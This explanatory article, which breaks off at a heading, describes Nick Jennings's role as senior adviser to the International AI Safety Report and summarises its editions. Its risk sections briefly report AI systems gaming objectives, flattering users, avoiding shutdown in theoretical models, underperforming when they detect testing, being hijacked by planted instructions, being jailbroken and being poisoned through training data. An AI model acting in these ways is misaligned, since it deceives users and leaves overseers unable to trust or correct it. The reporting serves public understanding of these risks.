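# Nick Jennings as senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report

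## The report, its senior advisers and Nick Jennings

The International AI Safety Report is a series of reviews of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage them. The series covers only general-purpose AI, which means AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text and code or generating images. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim report came out in May 2024, a first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Two shorter Key Updates appeared in October and November 2025.

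Nick Jennings, a British researcher on systems of interacting AI agents and the Vice-Chancellor of Loughborough University, is one of the report's senior advisers. His name is in all five publications. This alone is limited evidence of his role or views, because the published rules for senior advisers are very short and every publication has a disclaimer that separates its contents from the views of the people who worked on it.

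### How the report came about

Countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support the report, and the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. According to the UK government (2025), the UK AI Safety Institute hosts the secretariat, and the UK will continue to provide one until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. Staff at Mila, the Quebec AI institute to which Bengio belongs, share the work.

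At the summit the project was called the "State of the Science" report. On 1 February 2024 the UK government announced a new name, the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, in a press release titled *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. The present name came with the first full report. In the same press release the government cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the world's governments, as an inspiration for the report's rules. However, governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas Bengio has the final say on this report.

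The British state still has financial and legal ties to the project. It pays for secretariat staff, and the Crown owns the copyright. In the foreword to the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanks the government for its support and says it agreed that the scientists should have "complete independence".

The report also makes no policy recommendations, a rule that dates from the start and that the second full report follows. Being listed as a contributor therefore does not imply support for a particular law or regulator. Jennings has given his opinions about regulation elsewhere.

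### Who does what

The division of labour comes from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures.

As chair, Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report and makes the final decisions on its scope and content, down to the wording. He also appoints the members of the writing group, which drafts the text. Sören Mindermann was scientific lead and Daniel Privitera lead writer for the first two editions, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were lead writers of the second full report.

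Governments take part in the process through the Expert Advisory Panel. It began with 32 members, from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had a seat by January 2025. The Panel should meet at least twice during the making of each report, with the chair presiding, and its members comment on drafts. If they cannot agree, the chair decides. Members who disagree with a near-final draft can record their views in a footnote or an appendix. Afterwards, members are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a list of the Panel's membership.

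Senior advisers are a separate group, and no government nominates them. Jennings once advised the UK government on science, but he does not hold the UK's seat. Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, held it for the interim report, and Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, held it by January 2025.

### What senior advisers do

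Under the principles, the chair appoints senior expert advisers to provide "direction, advice, and support" to the writing group. The advisers should fit the report's general aims, which include a breadth of expert views and a diversity of backgrounds. The secretariat publishes their names, and they share credit as contributors.

The UK government set no term of office, number of meetings or expected workload for senior advisers, and the procedures have no rule on pay. Senior advisers do not have to approve the text. They also lack the Panel members' right to a dissenting footnote, so if Jennings objected to a passage, the procedures gave him no formal way to say so in print.

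These rules applied only to the interim report and the first full report, and the government intended to review them before any further edition. By July 2025, the UK government page that hosts them, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), listed one update since publication, a change to the Panel's membership list.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the work somewhat more fully in the second full report. Outside specialists first read early drafts. The senior advisers then read a consolidated draft, at the same stage as the Panel and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers and the chair consider all this feedback and use it "where appropriate".

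This sounds more like peer review than "direction", and it gives the senior advisers the same standing as several dozen outside organisations. Perhaps the role shrank between 2024 and 2026, or perhaps the earlier wording always slightly overstated it. The contributor pages do not show which, because they credit the senior advisers as a group without linking any of them to a chapter. There is no public record of what Jennings himself read, suggested or changed.

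### The disclaimer

According to the disclaimer on its contributor pages, the interim report "does not represent" what Bengio, any one writer or adviser, or any of the supporting governments thinks.

The disclaimer covers even Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for every word, probably because the report is a synthesis of existing research. Its contributors say openly that they disagree with one another on several questions, "minor and major", and someone can think the report describes a dispute fairly and still take a side in it.

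Readers can therefore conclude from Jennings's listing only that Bengio chose him, that he advised the writers in some way, and that he shares the credit. It would be a mistake to attribute the report's findings to him or to treat the disclaimer as a sign that he disagreed with them. His silence is also weak evidence of agreement, because senior advisers could not record dissent in a footnote.

The first full report and the October 2025 update keep the original wording. The November 2025 update, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), instead states that the text "does not necessarily represent" contributors' views, and the second full report uses the same phrase. The new wording is more accurate, since some contributors presumably agree with most of what they helped to produce. Readers who want to know what Jennings thinks still have to go to his own statements.

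### Jennings's name in each edition

| Publication | Date | Senior advisers | Jennings among them | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 26 | Yes | "does not represent" |
| First full report | January 2025 | 32 | Yes | "does not represent" |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | 23 | Yes | "does not represent" |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | 23 | Yes | "does not necessarily represent" |
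| Second full report | February 2026 | 24 | Yes | "does not necessarily represent" |

The group grew between the interim report and the first full report. Of the original 26, only Paul Christiano, who had left to join the US AI Safety Institute, dropped off the list. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists seven newcomers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

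The larger change to the list of senior advisers came during 2025. Nine were no longer listed by October, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the first Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University joined in time for the second full report.

Jennings is one of sixteen people who served throughout. The group also includes Stuart Russell, who has warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about the technology. The sixteen could not all share one set of opinions, which is a good practical reason for the disclaimer.

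### Jennings's background

Jennings has worked on AI agents since his doctorate, which he finished in 1992. The report uses the term more narrowly than his field does. In the first full report, Bengio defines AI agents as general-purpose AI systems that can act, plan and delegate on their own to achieve goals, with little or no human oversight. In the older and wider sense, an AI agent is any AI system that perceives its situation, decides what to do and acts towards a goal. Such a system can be quite simple and need not be general-purpose.

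A multi-agent system consists of several such agents, often with different owners and aims, that cooperate, compete or negotiate. One of Jennings's projects put a network of sensors on the Briksdalsbreen glacier in Norway. The sensors coordinated their readings to make good use of limited power. Other projects used automated negotiation to run engine production lines for Daimler-Chrysler and to schedule aircraft engine repairs with Rolls-Royce. *Professor Nick Jennings*, his official Loughborough University profile, describes these projects and his theoretical work on strategies for automated bargaining, how agents form coalitions, and models of trust and reputation among agents that may have different interests.

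Jennings was the UK government's first Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, from 2010 to 2015. He then became Vice-Provost for research and enterprise at Imperial College London, and he has led Loughborough University since October 2021. Bengio has not published reasons for choosing individual senior advisers, but Jennings's background suits the report. Security is one of its main subjects, and companies were investing heavily in AI agents by January 2025.

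Jennings also has business interests in the field. The principles include transparency about contributors' interests, but the contributor pages give little beyond names and affiliations. Jennings lists his in Loughborough University's *Register of Interests*, which he signed on 6 July 2026. He declares personal directorships or company interests in Aerogility and Sentient Sports, and a directorship of Midlands Mindforge on the university's behalf. He is also a board adviser to Reliance Cyber Science and a board member of TransHumanity. The profile also names the security company Darktrace among the start-ups he has been involved with, but he does not declare it as a current interest.

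None of these companies is a leading developer of general-purpose AI, so the register shows no direct stake in the firms whose models the report mainly assesses. Like most people with his expertise, he still has a milder interest in how governments treat AI and cyber security in general. He declares no paid employment outside the university, which is consistent with the advisory role being unpaid but does not prove it. The register does not list the advisory role.

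### His views on regulation and partnership

Jennings set out his general position in an interview about generative AI, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Nick Jennings FREng FRS*. The interview is undated, but he speaks in it as Vice-Chancellor and discusses ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. The introduction to the Academy's series that includes it, *Engineering Responsible AI*, mentions the major elections of 2024. These details suggest that he gave the interview in 2023 or 2024, probably before the interim report came out.

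Jennings wanted governments to focus regulation on the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. He argued that risks and opportunities differ between sectors, so rules for each sector make more sense than one set for everything. He also warned against "AI exceptionalism", the habit of treating general problems as peculiar to AI. His example was bias, which is just as undesirable in ordinary software but gets much less attention there.

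Bengio and the report's writers start instead from one kind of technology, general-purpose AI, and follow its risks across every sector. The two approaches are compatible, since a regulator for medicine or finance could draw on a general assessment. But some risks don't clearly belong to any one sector. A model that helps an attacker break into computer systems is a problem for hospitals, banks and power companies at once. Jennings himself raised cyber security as a present danger, saying attackers were already using generative AI to build better attacks, but he did not explain in the interview how regulation by domain would deal with that.

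Jennings took a middle position on when to regulate AI. He thought governments could regulate "too hard and too early" or wait until it was too late. The International AI Safety Report later used the term "evidence dilemma" for a similar problem, the choice between acting on a risk before the evidence is firm and waiting until it may be too late.

Jennings was impatient with the public debate, whose tone he called "overly doom laden". He said that predictions that AI would take everyone's job or end humanity were not the views of many in the field. The interim report is more guarded on the most serious risks, and Bengio presents their likelihood as disputed among researchers. Jennings also compared how ChatGPT works to predictive text on a phone and said that it did not understand a conversation as people do. He was talking about an early chatbot, and he might describe the models of 2026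 differently.

In the part of the interview closest to his research, Jennings said that computers have rigid interfaces and people have to adapt to them. He wanted systems that collaborate better, solve problems alongside people and give better advice, and he thought the public should have a say in what those interactions are like. He doubted that one all-knowing AI would ever serve everybody, and expected many systems, each with partial knowledge of particular people or organisations, that would "cooperate, coordinate, and compete". By October 2025, Bengio and colleagues were describing new methods for getting AI agents to coordinate with one another, though most of the agents they described still worked in controlled settings and were not very reliable.

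## The interim report of May 2024 and Jennings's statement

The interim report came out on 17 May 2024, the week before the AI Seoul Summit. Seventy-five experts contributed to it over about six months. Its findings on what AI could do are now out of date because they concern models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, but the International AI Safety Report 2026 still sorts risks into the same three groups.

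### How capabilities had grown

Bengio measured progress from 2019, when the most advanced language model, GPT-2, could not reliably produce a coherent paragraph and sometimes failed to count to ten. By early 2024 the best models could hold long conversations, write short computer programs and score highly on university entrance exams. Most experts agreed that AI still could not use a robot to do useful household tasks, reliably avoid false statements or develop entirely new complex ideas.

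Many researchers put most of this growth down to "scaling", which means training models with more computing power ("compute") and more data. Developers also found better algorithms, so each unit of compute went further. The interim report has these estimates for leading models:

| What grew | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used for training | 4 times |
| Size of the training dataset | 2.5 times |
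| Efficiency of training algorithms | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Energy used by chips during training | 3 times |
| Efficiency of hardware | 1.3 times |

Fourfold growth a year amounts to a 64-fold increase over three years. If the trends held, Bengio expected that by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models published in 2023, using methods 3 to 20 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these ranges give 120 to 2,000 times as much effective compute.

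The table also shows why the trend might not hold. Hardware was improving far more slowly than compute was growing, so most of the growth came from companies buying more chips. That could continue only while they had the money, electricity and chips, and a new chip factory takes three to five years to build. Some researchers also thought good text from the internet could run short by 2030.

Nobody could predict exactly what a new model would be able to do from the amount of compute used to train it. Researchers had found "scaling laws", formulas that predict how much better a model gets at guessing the next word as it grows. These formulas are based on patterns in past data, which may not continue. They are also little help in predicting when a particular skill will appear, and some skills, such as adding large numbers step by step, seemed to appear suddenly.

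### The dispute over the pace of progress

Some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely.

Researchers disagreed mainly about how to interpret the progress so far. One group saw real gains in understanding and reasoning, and thought that much more compute, with perhaps a few moderate new ideas, could lead to AI that performs at a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks.

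The sceptics thought the gains were shallower than they looked. They believed deep learning, the method behind all these models, lacked basic parts of intelligence such as causal reasoning, common sense and forming abstractions from a few examples. They could point to strange failures, such as a model that had learned from the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" but could not automatically say who the ninth Chancellor was. If they were right, progress would have to wait for conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and hard to predict.

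Bengio did not pick a side, and noted that the two views could both be true. Models could reason worse than most people and still improve with each generation.

The forecast of a slowdown has fared badly since then, at least in mathematics. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. Williams says that Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude and that independent mathematicians checked it by computer the next day. This does not settle how fast AI will improve, or whether it will improve as quickly outside mathematics.

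### Three groups of risk

Bengio and the writers sorted the risks by how the harm comes about.

The first group is malicious use, where someone sets out to do harm with AI. In phishing, for example, fraudsters trick people into handing over passwords or other sensitive information, and AI lets them write more messages and tailor them to each victim. In one sample of email accounts, researchers found a 135% rise in new kinds of phishing attacks between January and February 2023, which they linked to the spread of ChatGPT.

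Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intends. A biased model might treat job applicants unfairly because of their race, gender or disability, for instance.

Systemic risks come from the wide adoption of AI, and the labour market is the clearest example. By one estimate, AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, by automating much of the work or changing how people do it. Many economists expected new jobs to make up for some or all of the losses. Few of them took seriously the possibility that demand for human labour would collapse. The interim report is close to Jennings on this point, as he dismissed the prediction that AI would take everyone's job.

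The three groups are not ranked, and the evidence within each was very uneven. Scams and fake pornographic images of real people were already well documented. But Bengio found no strong evidence that the AI of the time helped people make biological weapons, and no substantial evidence that it could automate sophisticated cyberattacks.

The interim report also discusses conditions that make several risks worse at once. One is the development of AI agents, which is close to Jennings's research. Companies wanted agents that needed less human involvement because they would be faster and cheaper, but such agents also get less oversight. The agents of early 2024 were unreliable at tasks with many steps, but they were improving fast. Within a few months, accuracy on two difficult tests had risen to 2.2 and 7.1 times that of strong GPT-4 baselines.

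### Loss of control

The interim report classed loss of control as a malfunction. It used the term for a future scenario in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI agents, even once it is clear that they are causing harm.

Experts broadly agreed that the AI of 2024 was not capable enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control. They disagreed about future systems. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention.

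There was some evidence for concern, but it was indirect. AI systems sometimes "game" their objectives by meeting them in ways their developers did not want. Chatbots, for example, had learned to agree with users regardless of the truth, because users rate agreement highly. In mathematical models of idealised agents, many agents gather resources and avoid being switched off because this helps them reach almost any goal. But most of that work assumes that the agent's goal is chosen at random, whereas real developers have a lot of influence over their systems' goals.

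People could also give control away. Competition might push companies and governments to hand important decisions to AI and then rely on it so heavily that they stop checking its decisions.

Bengio added that even an irreversible loss of control need not be a catastrophe. Computer viruses have spread beyond anyone's ability to recall them, and the internet still works. Because there was no agreed way to estimate the likelihood of losing control, the interim report relied on expert opinion and acknowledged that opinion cannot replace research. This is more useful than a single probability would have been because it shows where evidence is lacking, but it gives policymakers little idea of how much to spend on the problem.

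### The limits of technical safeguards

Bengio found that no known method gave strong assurances against harm from general-purpose AI.

One common safeguard was adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model with inputs meant to make it misbehave, then train it to respond properly. This helps against attacks the developers have thought of, but other people could usually find a new one with low to moderate effort. The training also sometimes made models more vulnerable to attacks it had not covered.

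Testing had a similar gap. Evaluators tried a model on many inputs, but these spot checks could miss how it behaved with other users or in another language. Developers also had only very limited ways to look inside a model to see why it gave a particular answer.

Older industries have stricter standards. Some nuclear regulators require operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Nobody could make a comparable calculation for general-purpose AI. The practical advice was to use several layers of protection, so that if one fails another may still work.

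### What Jennings said

The UK government's press release *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* quotes Jennings on the interim report under "Additional supporting quotes". He said he was delighted to have been part of the group. He added that only "diverse perspectives from around the globe" could truly highlight "the potential and the uncertainties" in developing AI and its applications, which affect all societies.

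Jennings's statement is mostly praise for how the group worked. He mentioned none of the report's findings and did not use the words "risk" or "safety", although the report is about AI safety. He described the group as having looked at both opportunities and challenges. That is more balanced than its actual remit, since the writers concentrated on risks and did not try to assess the benefits in full.

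Jennings's reference to uncertainty fits the interim report, where Bengio concluded that very good and very bad outcomes both seemed possible. Jennings did not say which outcomes he thought more likely or whether loss of control worried him, and he did not rank the risks or recommend any policy.

The rule against policy recommendations cannot fully explain this, because it applied to the report's text, and other senior advisers went further in their statements on the same page. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University said AI urgently needed democratic governance. She wanted public leaders to act on bias, disinformation and national security risks, which she saw as present-day harms, while preparing for more powerful systems.

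John McDermid, who directs the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, thought the report would be particularly relevant to people who wish to apply the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that society should guard against a serious possible harm before the proof is complete. McDermid did not endorse the principle himself, and Jennings did not mention it. Bengio invoked it in the interim report's conclusion, but only to argue for building consensus and putting resources into understanding and addressing the risks.

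Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University was even briefer than Jennings, calling the report timely and authoritative in a single line. So Jennings was not unusually guarded, and people rarely express doubts when they give a supportive quotation for a government press release. His statement is good evidence that he valued the international process, but we can't infer much from it about his views on any particular risk.

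Jennings did not mention the report in his university newsletter two weeks later. *From the Vice-Chancellor* (Jennings, 2024) covered a new provost, a green energy prize and the university's sport. The omission is unsurprising in a newsletter about Loughborough's own business.

### The "Differing views" page

Bengio printed the Panel's remaining disagreements on a page headed "Differing views". The page has two notes, both from Ireland's representative, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland.

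In the first, Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future as open, but thought its language could make readers think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. Policymakers might then take less notice of the text, he thought. His objection resembles Jennings's complaint about the public debate, although there is no sign that Jennings thought the same of the interim report.

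In his second note, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and the regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments done before AI systems are developed and deployed, and called leaving them out a significant omission.

The first full report appears to answer the complaint about tone. In January 2025 Bengio listed "AI does not happen to us" among the key findings, and acknowledged that uncertainty about the future can make people fatalistic. He also wrote that AI helps people and organisations most of the time, and that its benefits are vast but outside the report's scope. He did not mention Seoighe, so the connection is an inference.

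The request for wider coverage was less successful in the end. The second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is narrower than the first. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. It leaves broader concerns, including human rights, to other assessments such as that of the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI.

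### The Carnegie Endowment's criticism

In August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a more detailed critique, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, after a workshop it had held with Oxford University researchers. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) considered the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of risks from advanced AI. One of them, Kwan Yee Ng, belonged to Bengio's writing group, so they were not complete outsiders.

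They saw four limitations:

- The scope was narrow. It left out tools such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already affect many people.
- It covered only risks, although many countries care at least as much about the benefits. Here they cited Seoighe's note on tone.
- Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The UK had also set the procedures alone and given the chair full editorial control.
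- The writers used only published sources. They had no way to take in secret or company-owned data, or to hear from the public.

Pouget and colleagues regarded these as inevitable compromises and argued that no single organisation could fix them all. Involving more governments makes a report more legitimate, but it also slows the work and gives political interests more chances to dilute the findings. Requiring peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but excludes the newest information, much of which companies hold.

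Their solution was two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a separate report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. They suggested three possible hosts for the second report: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body that coordinates scientific organisations. But the institutes came from a small group of friendly and mostly wealthy countries, the OECD might struggle to include China as an equal, and the Science Council had less secure funding.

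Contributors had similar worries about who was taking part. Chinasa Okolo, who had written about bias and under-represented languages for the interim report, called for more governments, researchers and civil society groups from the Global South. Okolo (2024) argued in *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* that a wider range of perspectives was crucial for dealing with AI's harms and sharing its benefits.

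Later editions dealt with some of this. Bengio had kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but for the first full report he added reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. He had already announced in May 2024 that he would seek their evidence, so this was not really a concession to Carnegie. Asking companies to comment on a draft also falls well short of the regular channel for company data that Pouget and colleagues wanted.

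The 2026 report's narrower scope fits the two-report plan quite well, with the UN panel taking the broader subjects. The secretariat had not moved by February 2026. Pouget and colleagues had thought the UK-led process might have to continue until something else was ready.

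## The first full report of January 2025 and the updates that followed

The first full report came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its 96 contributors considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. Bengio kept the interim report's three groups of risk. The biggest change since May 2024 was that models had become much better at science and programming.

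### Reasoning models and the note on o3

Until 2024, developers improved their models mostly by training them with more computing power and data. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long "chain of thought" before it answers. It breaks a problem into steps and can try several approaches. Each answer takes longer and costs more to produce, but is often better.

One test of the difference was GPQA Diamond, which has multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. People without PhD-level expertise in the subject get them wrong even with internet access. GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024, and a preview of o1 scored 70% that September, matching people with a PhD in the relevant subject. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 scored 83% and GPT-4o 13%.

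Two studies found that capabilities rise roughly with the logarithm of the computing power a model uses to answer. Each gain of the same size therefore requires multiplying the computing power, which soon becomes expensive. But using more computing power to answer gave companies a second way to improve a model, after training was finished. This complicates regulation, because a model that passes a safety test on release may become more capable later.

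The new models still made odd mistakes. When researchers added obviously irrelevant sentences to primary-school maths problems, the accuracy of a preview version of o1 fell by 17.5%. Some researchers concluded that such models could not really reason, but others disagreed.

In the eight weeks between the evidence deadline and publication, OpenAI shared early results for its next model, o3. Bengio added a note about them at the front of the report. On some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, o3 did much better than any earlier model and beat many human experts. It also made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach.

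Bengio took this as evidence that progress might stay fast or even speed up. He asked readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written, but noted that nobody outside the company knew how o3 would perform on open-ended, real-world tasks.

### AI agents

In one evaluation, agents attempted 77 tasks, from exploiting simple weaknesses in websites to training machine-learning models. Leading models with added software for planning and using tools completed nearly 40% of them, about as many as people given 30 minutes per task. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score rose from 2% in October 2023 to 26% around the time of the interim report and 42% by the end of 2024. Agents still failed most tasks that required many steps.

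Bengio's main worry about agents was still the lack of supervision. Users might not know what their agents were doing. Attackers could "hijack" an agent by leaving instructions where it would come across them. Interactions between agents, which Jennings studies, could also create complex new risks.

Some researchers argued that an advanced agent's good behaviour in a test proves little about how it will behave in real use if it can plan far ahead and tell the two apart. Experts still broadly agreed that the AI of the time could not cause a loss of control, but Bengio reported modest progress towards some of the abilities this would probably require, such as evading human oversight.

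### Biological weapons

In May 2024, Bengio found no strong evidence that AI helped people make biological weapons. By January 2025, the evidence was stronger, though most of it was about written plans and answers.

OpenAI compared o1's plans for producing known biological threats with plans by experts with PhDs. Evaluators preferred the model's plans 72% of the time, and some of these plans contained details they could not find online. They also preferred its laboratory instructions 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts with planning and raised its assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium".

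These tests had large gaps. OpenAI had not measured how useful o1 was to novices, and the model's instructions sometimes left out crucial safety information, such as when a step could produce an explosive. Even with a good plan, making a weapon takes materials, expertise and skilled physical work. Much of the evidence about real attackers is classified, so outsiders cannot easily check how much a better plan would help an attacker.

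In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues cited a study in which language models were better at troubleshooting virology experiments than 94% of the experts tested. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra protections. Anthropic and OpenAI had no firm evidence that their models were dangerous but could not rule it out, and Google DeepMind saw early warning signs in its model's technical knowledge.

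*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a later randomised trial of practical work, with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

The trial is better evidence about novices than any comparison of written plans, and it suggests hands-on skill was still a barrier. But a trial of this size could miss a modest effect, and it does not show how much AI helps trained biologists. The models have also improved since.

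### Cyberattacks

The evidence on hacking changed quickly too. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, teams built AI systems to find and fix flaws in real open-source software. There, o1 detected 79% of the flaws by itself, compared with 21% for GPT-4o. Google used AI to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the flaw was then fixed.

Breaking into an unfamiliar system is harder than searching code for mistakes, because one wrong character can ruin an attack. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the best model's score rose only from 10% to 17.5% between March and June 2024. Without guidance, models could not solve any exercise that took the best human teams more than 11 minutes.

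Bengio did not predict whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Attackers would benefit if AI automated their work faster than it automated the matching defences, or if the same tools were unavailable to defenders such as hospitals, which have small security budgets and old, complicated networks.

By October 2025 one AI system in the same US competition had found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought AI would "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more effective by 2027. Bengio and colleagues still saw people working with AI as the main near-term threat, because AI had trouble carrying out a whole attack alone.

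### The evidence dilemma

Bengio's own example of the evidence dilemma was cheating by students, which went from negligible to widespread within a year as general-purpose AI spread.

Suppose a university had wanted to prevent AI cheating. A year before the problem appeared, it had almost no evidence of it, and redesigning every exam would have been expensive and possibly pointless. A year later there was plenty of evidence, but students were already cheating. The faster a risk grows, the less time there is between the first good evidence and the harm. That makes preparation more valuable, but it has to start before anyone can be sure the risk is real.

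The case for acting early is strongest when the harm is hard to undo. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded copies of it, whereas a university can change its exams after a bad year. Laws also take time to write, and a sudden jump in AI capabilities could make a late response useless.

On the other hand, a rule based on weak evidence may target the wrong thing or fail to work. It can also block useful research. Scientists designing medicines often need the same biological knowledge that could help someone design a toxin, and security researchers have to study attacks to defend against them.

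Bengio described two approaches that might ease the dilemma. Companies can agree in advance to add specific protections if a model shows a specific dangerous ability, or governments can require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. Both depend on tests that detect dangerous abilities in time. Bengio considered existing tests immature, and a model could pass them and still be unsafe.

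The biology evidence shows how difficult it is to choose between acting early and waiting for proof. Some companies added protections in 2025 before they had proof, and the trial with novices later gave some support to people who thought the danger was exaggerated. But the trial covered only novices and the models of mid-2025, so a company that had waited for the results would still not have known how dangerous its next model was.

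### The Key Updates

Bengio explained in the foreword to the first Key Update, published in October 2025, that AI was changing too fast for a yearly report to keep up. Important changes could happen within months, sometimes weeks, as the late note on o3 had already shown.

The first update covered capabilities and what they meant for risks. The largest recent gains had come from training models to reason step by step and giving them more computing power when they answer, although the four largest models so far had also come out in 2025.

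| Measure | Earlier result | Result in the October 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in over 100 fields | Under 5% (models of early 2024) | About 26% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | About 40% (late 2024) | Over 60% |
| Length of task that AI completes half the time | 18 minutes (a year earlier) | Over 2 hours |

The last row measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Several models also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

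Results in realistic settings were much weaker. In a simulated software company, the best agents completed 30% of 175 office tasks. On open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. High test scores can also be misleading if a model has seen the questions in training. One analysis found signs that models had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified.

The evidence on productivity was mixed. In large workplace experiments, developers with AI tools completed 26% more tasks. But in a smaller study, 16 experienced developers working on code they knew well took 19% longer with AI. The effect on overall employment and wages was still small.

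The first update also described a problem for safety testing. In some laboratory studies, models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour, for example by doing worse than they could. It was unclear how often this would happen in normal use.

The second Key Update, published in November 2025, covered safeguards. Bengio reported that developers were adopting the layered protection that the interim report had described. They needed it because attackers with ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model of any size misbehave on certain prompts.

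Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were harder still to protect, and they were less than a year behind the best closed models. Developers had tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others could undo this by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the data before training looked more promising.

At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. These policies describe how a company will test its most capable models and what it will do if they become dangerous. Bengio and colleagues saw a weakness in that many of the measures were voluntary and companies had been inconsistent in keeping earlier promises. They also found that the frameworks lacked a clear method for deciding how much risk was acceptable. The number of frameworks is therefore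 better evidence of what companies intend to do than of how safe their models are.

Researchers were developing ways to give AI agents verifiable identities, record their actions and let users limit what the agents are allowed to do. It was too early to tell whether these methods would work on a large scale.

### What Jennings said in 2025

Jennings has made no known public comment on the January report or either Key Update. The government's press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, quotes only Bengio and two ministers, Peter Kyle of the UK and Clara Chappaz of France. Jennings did not mention the report in his university newsletter of 4 February, which covered a staff survey, new digital laboratories and local flooding, or the first Key Update in his newsletter of 13 November. None of this is evidence of what he thought of the report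 or the updates.

He did write about AI more generally. In May, Jennings (2025) wrote in *Is Artificial Intelligence a threat to your job?* that AI could raise productivity but might also have a negative effect on jobs. He wanted schools, universities and employers to prepare people for the change, and said everyone should keep asking "what are the risks, what benefits might it bring".

In November, Jennings and a colleague, Sam Grogan, wrote *In learning, AI must become a co-creator, not a shortcut* (Grogan and Jennings, 2025), about AI in universities. They expected a "long and unpredictable trajectory of impacts" and worried that people were becoming less able to tell fact from fiction, but they were mostly optimistic. They wanted students to learn to question what AI produces and to use it as a creative partner without letting it think for them.

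At Loughborough, Jennings also had to deal with the risk that Bengio used to explain the evidence dilemma. In his newsletter of 22 December, Jennings wrote that the university had introduced ethical guidance on AI in coursework and exams, and had given all staff and students access to an AI chatbot. He recommended that staff start using AI daily or weekly, and promised training on when to use it and, "importantly", when not to.

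## The second report of February 2026 and what Jennings said about it

The second full report came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in India, and covers evidence published before December 2025. Jennings commented on it at greater length than on any earlier edition. Later in the year he wrote two essays about societies of AI agents, which the report covers only briefly.

### What was new in the findings

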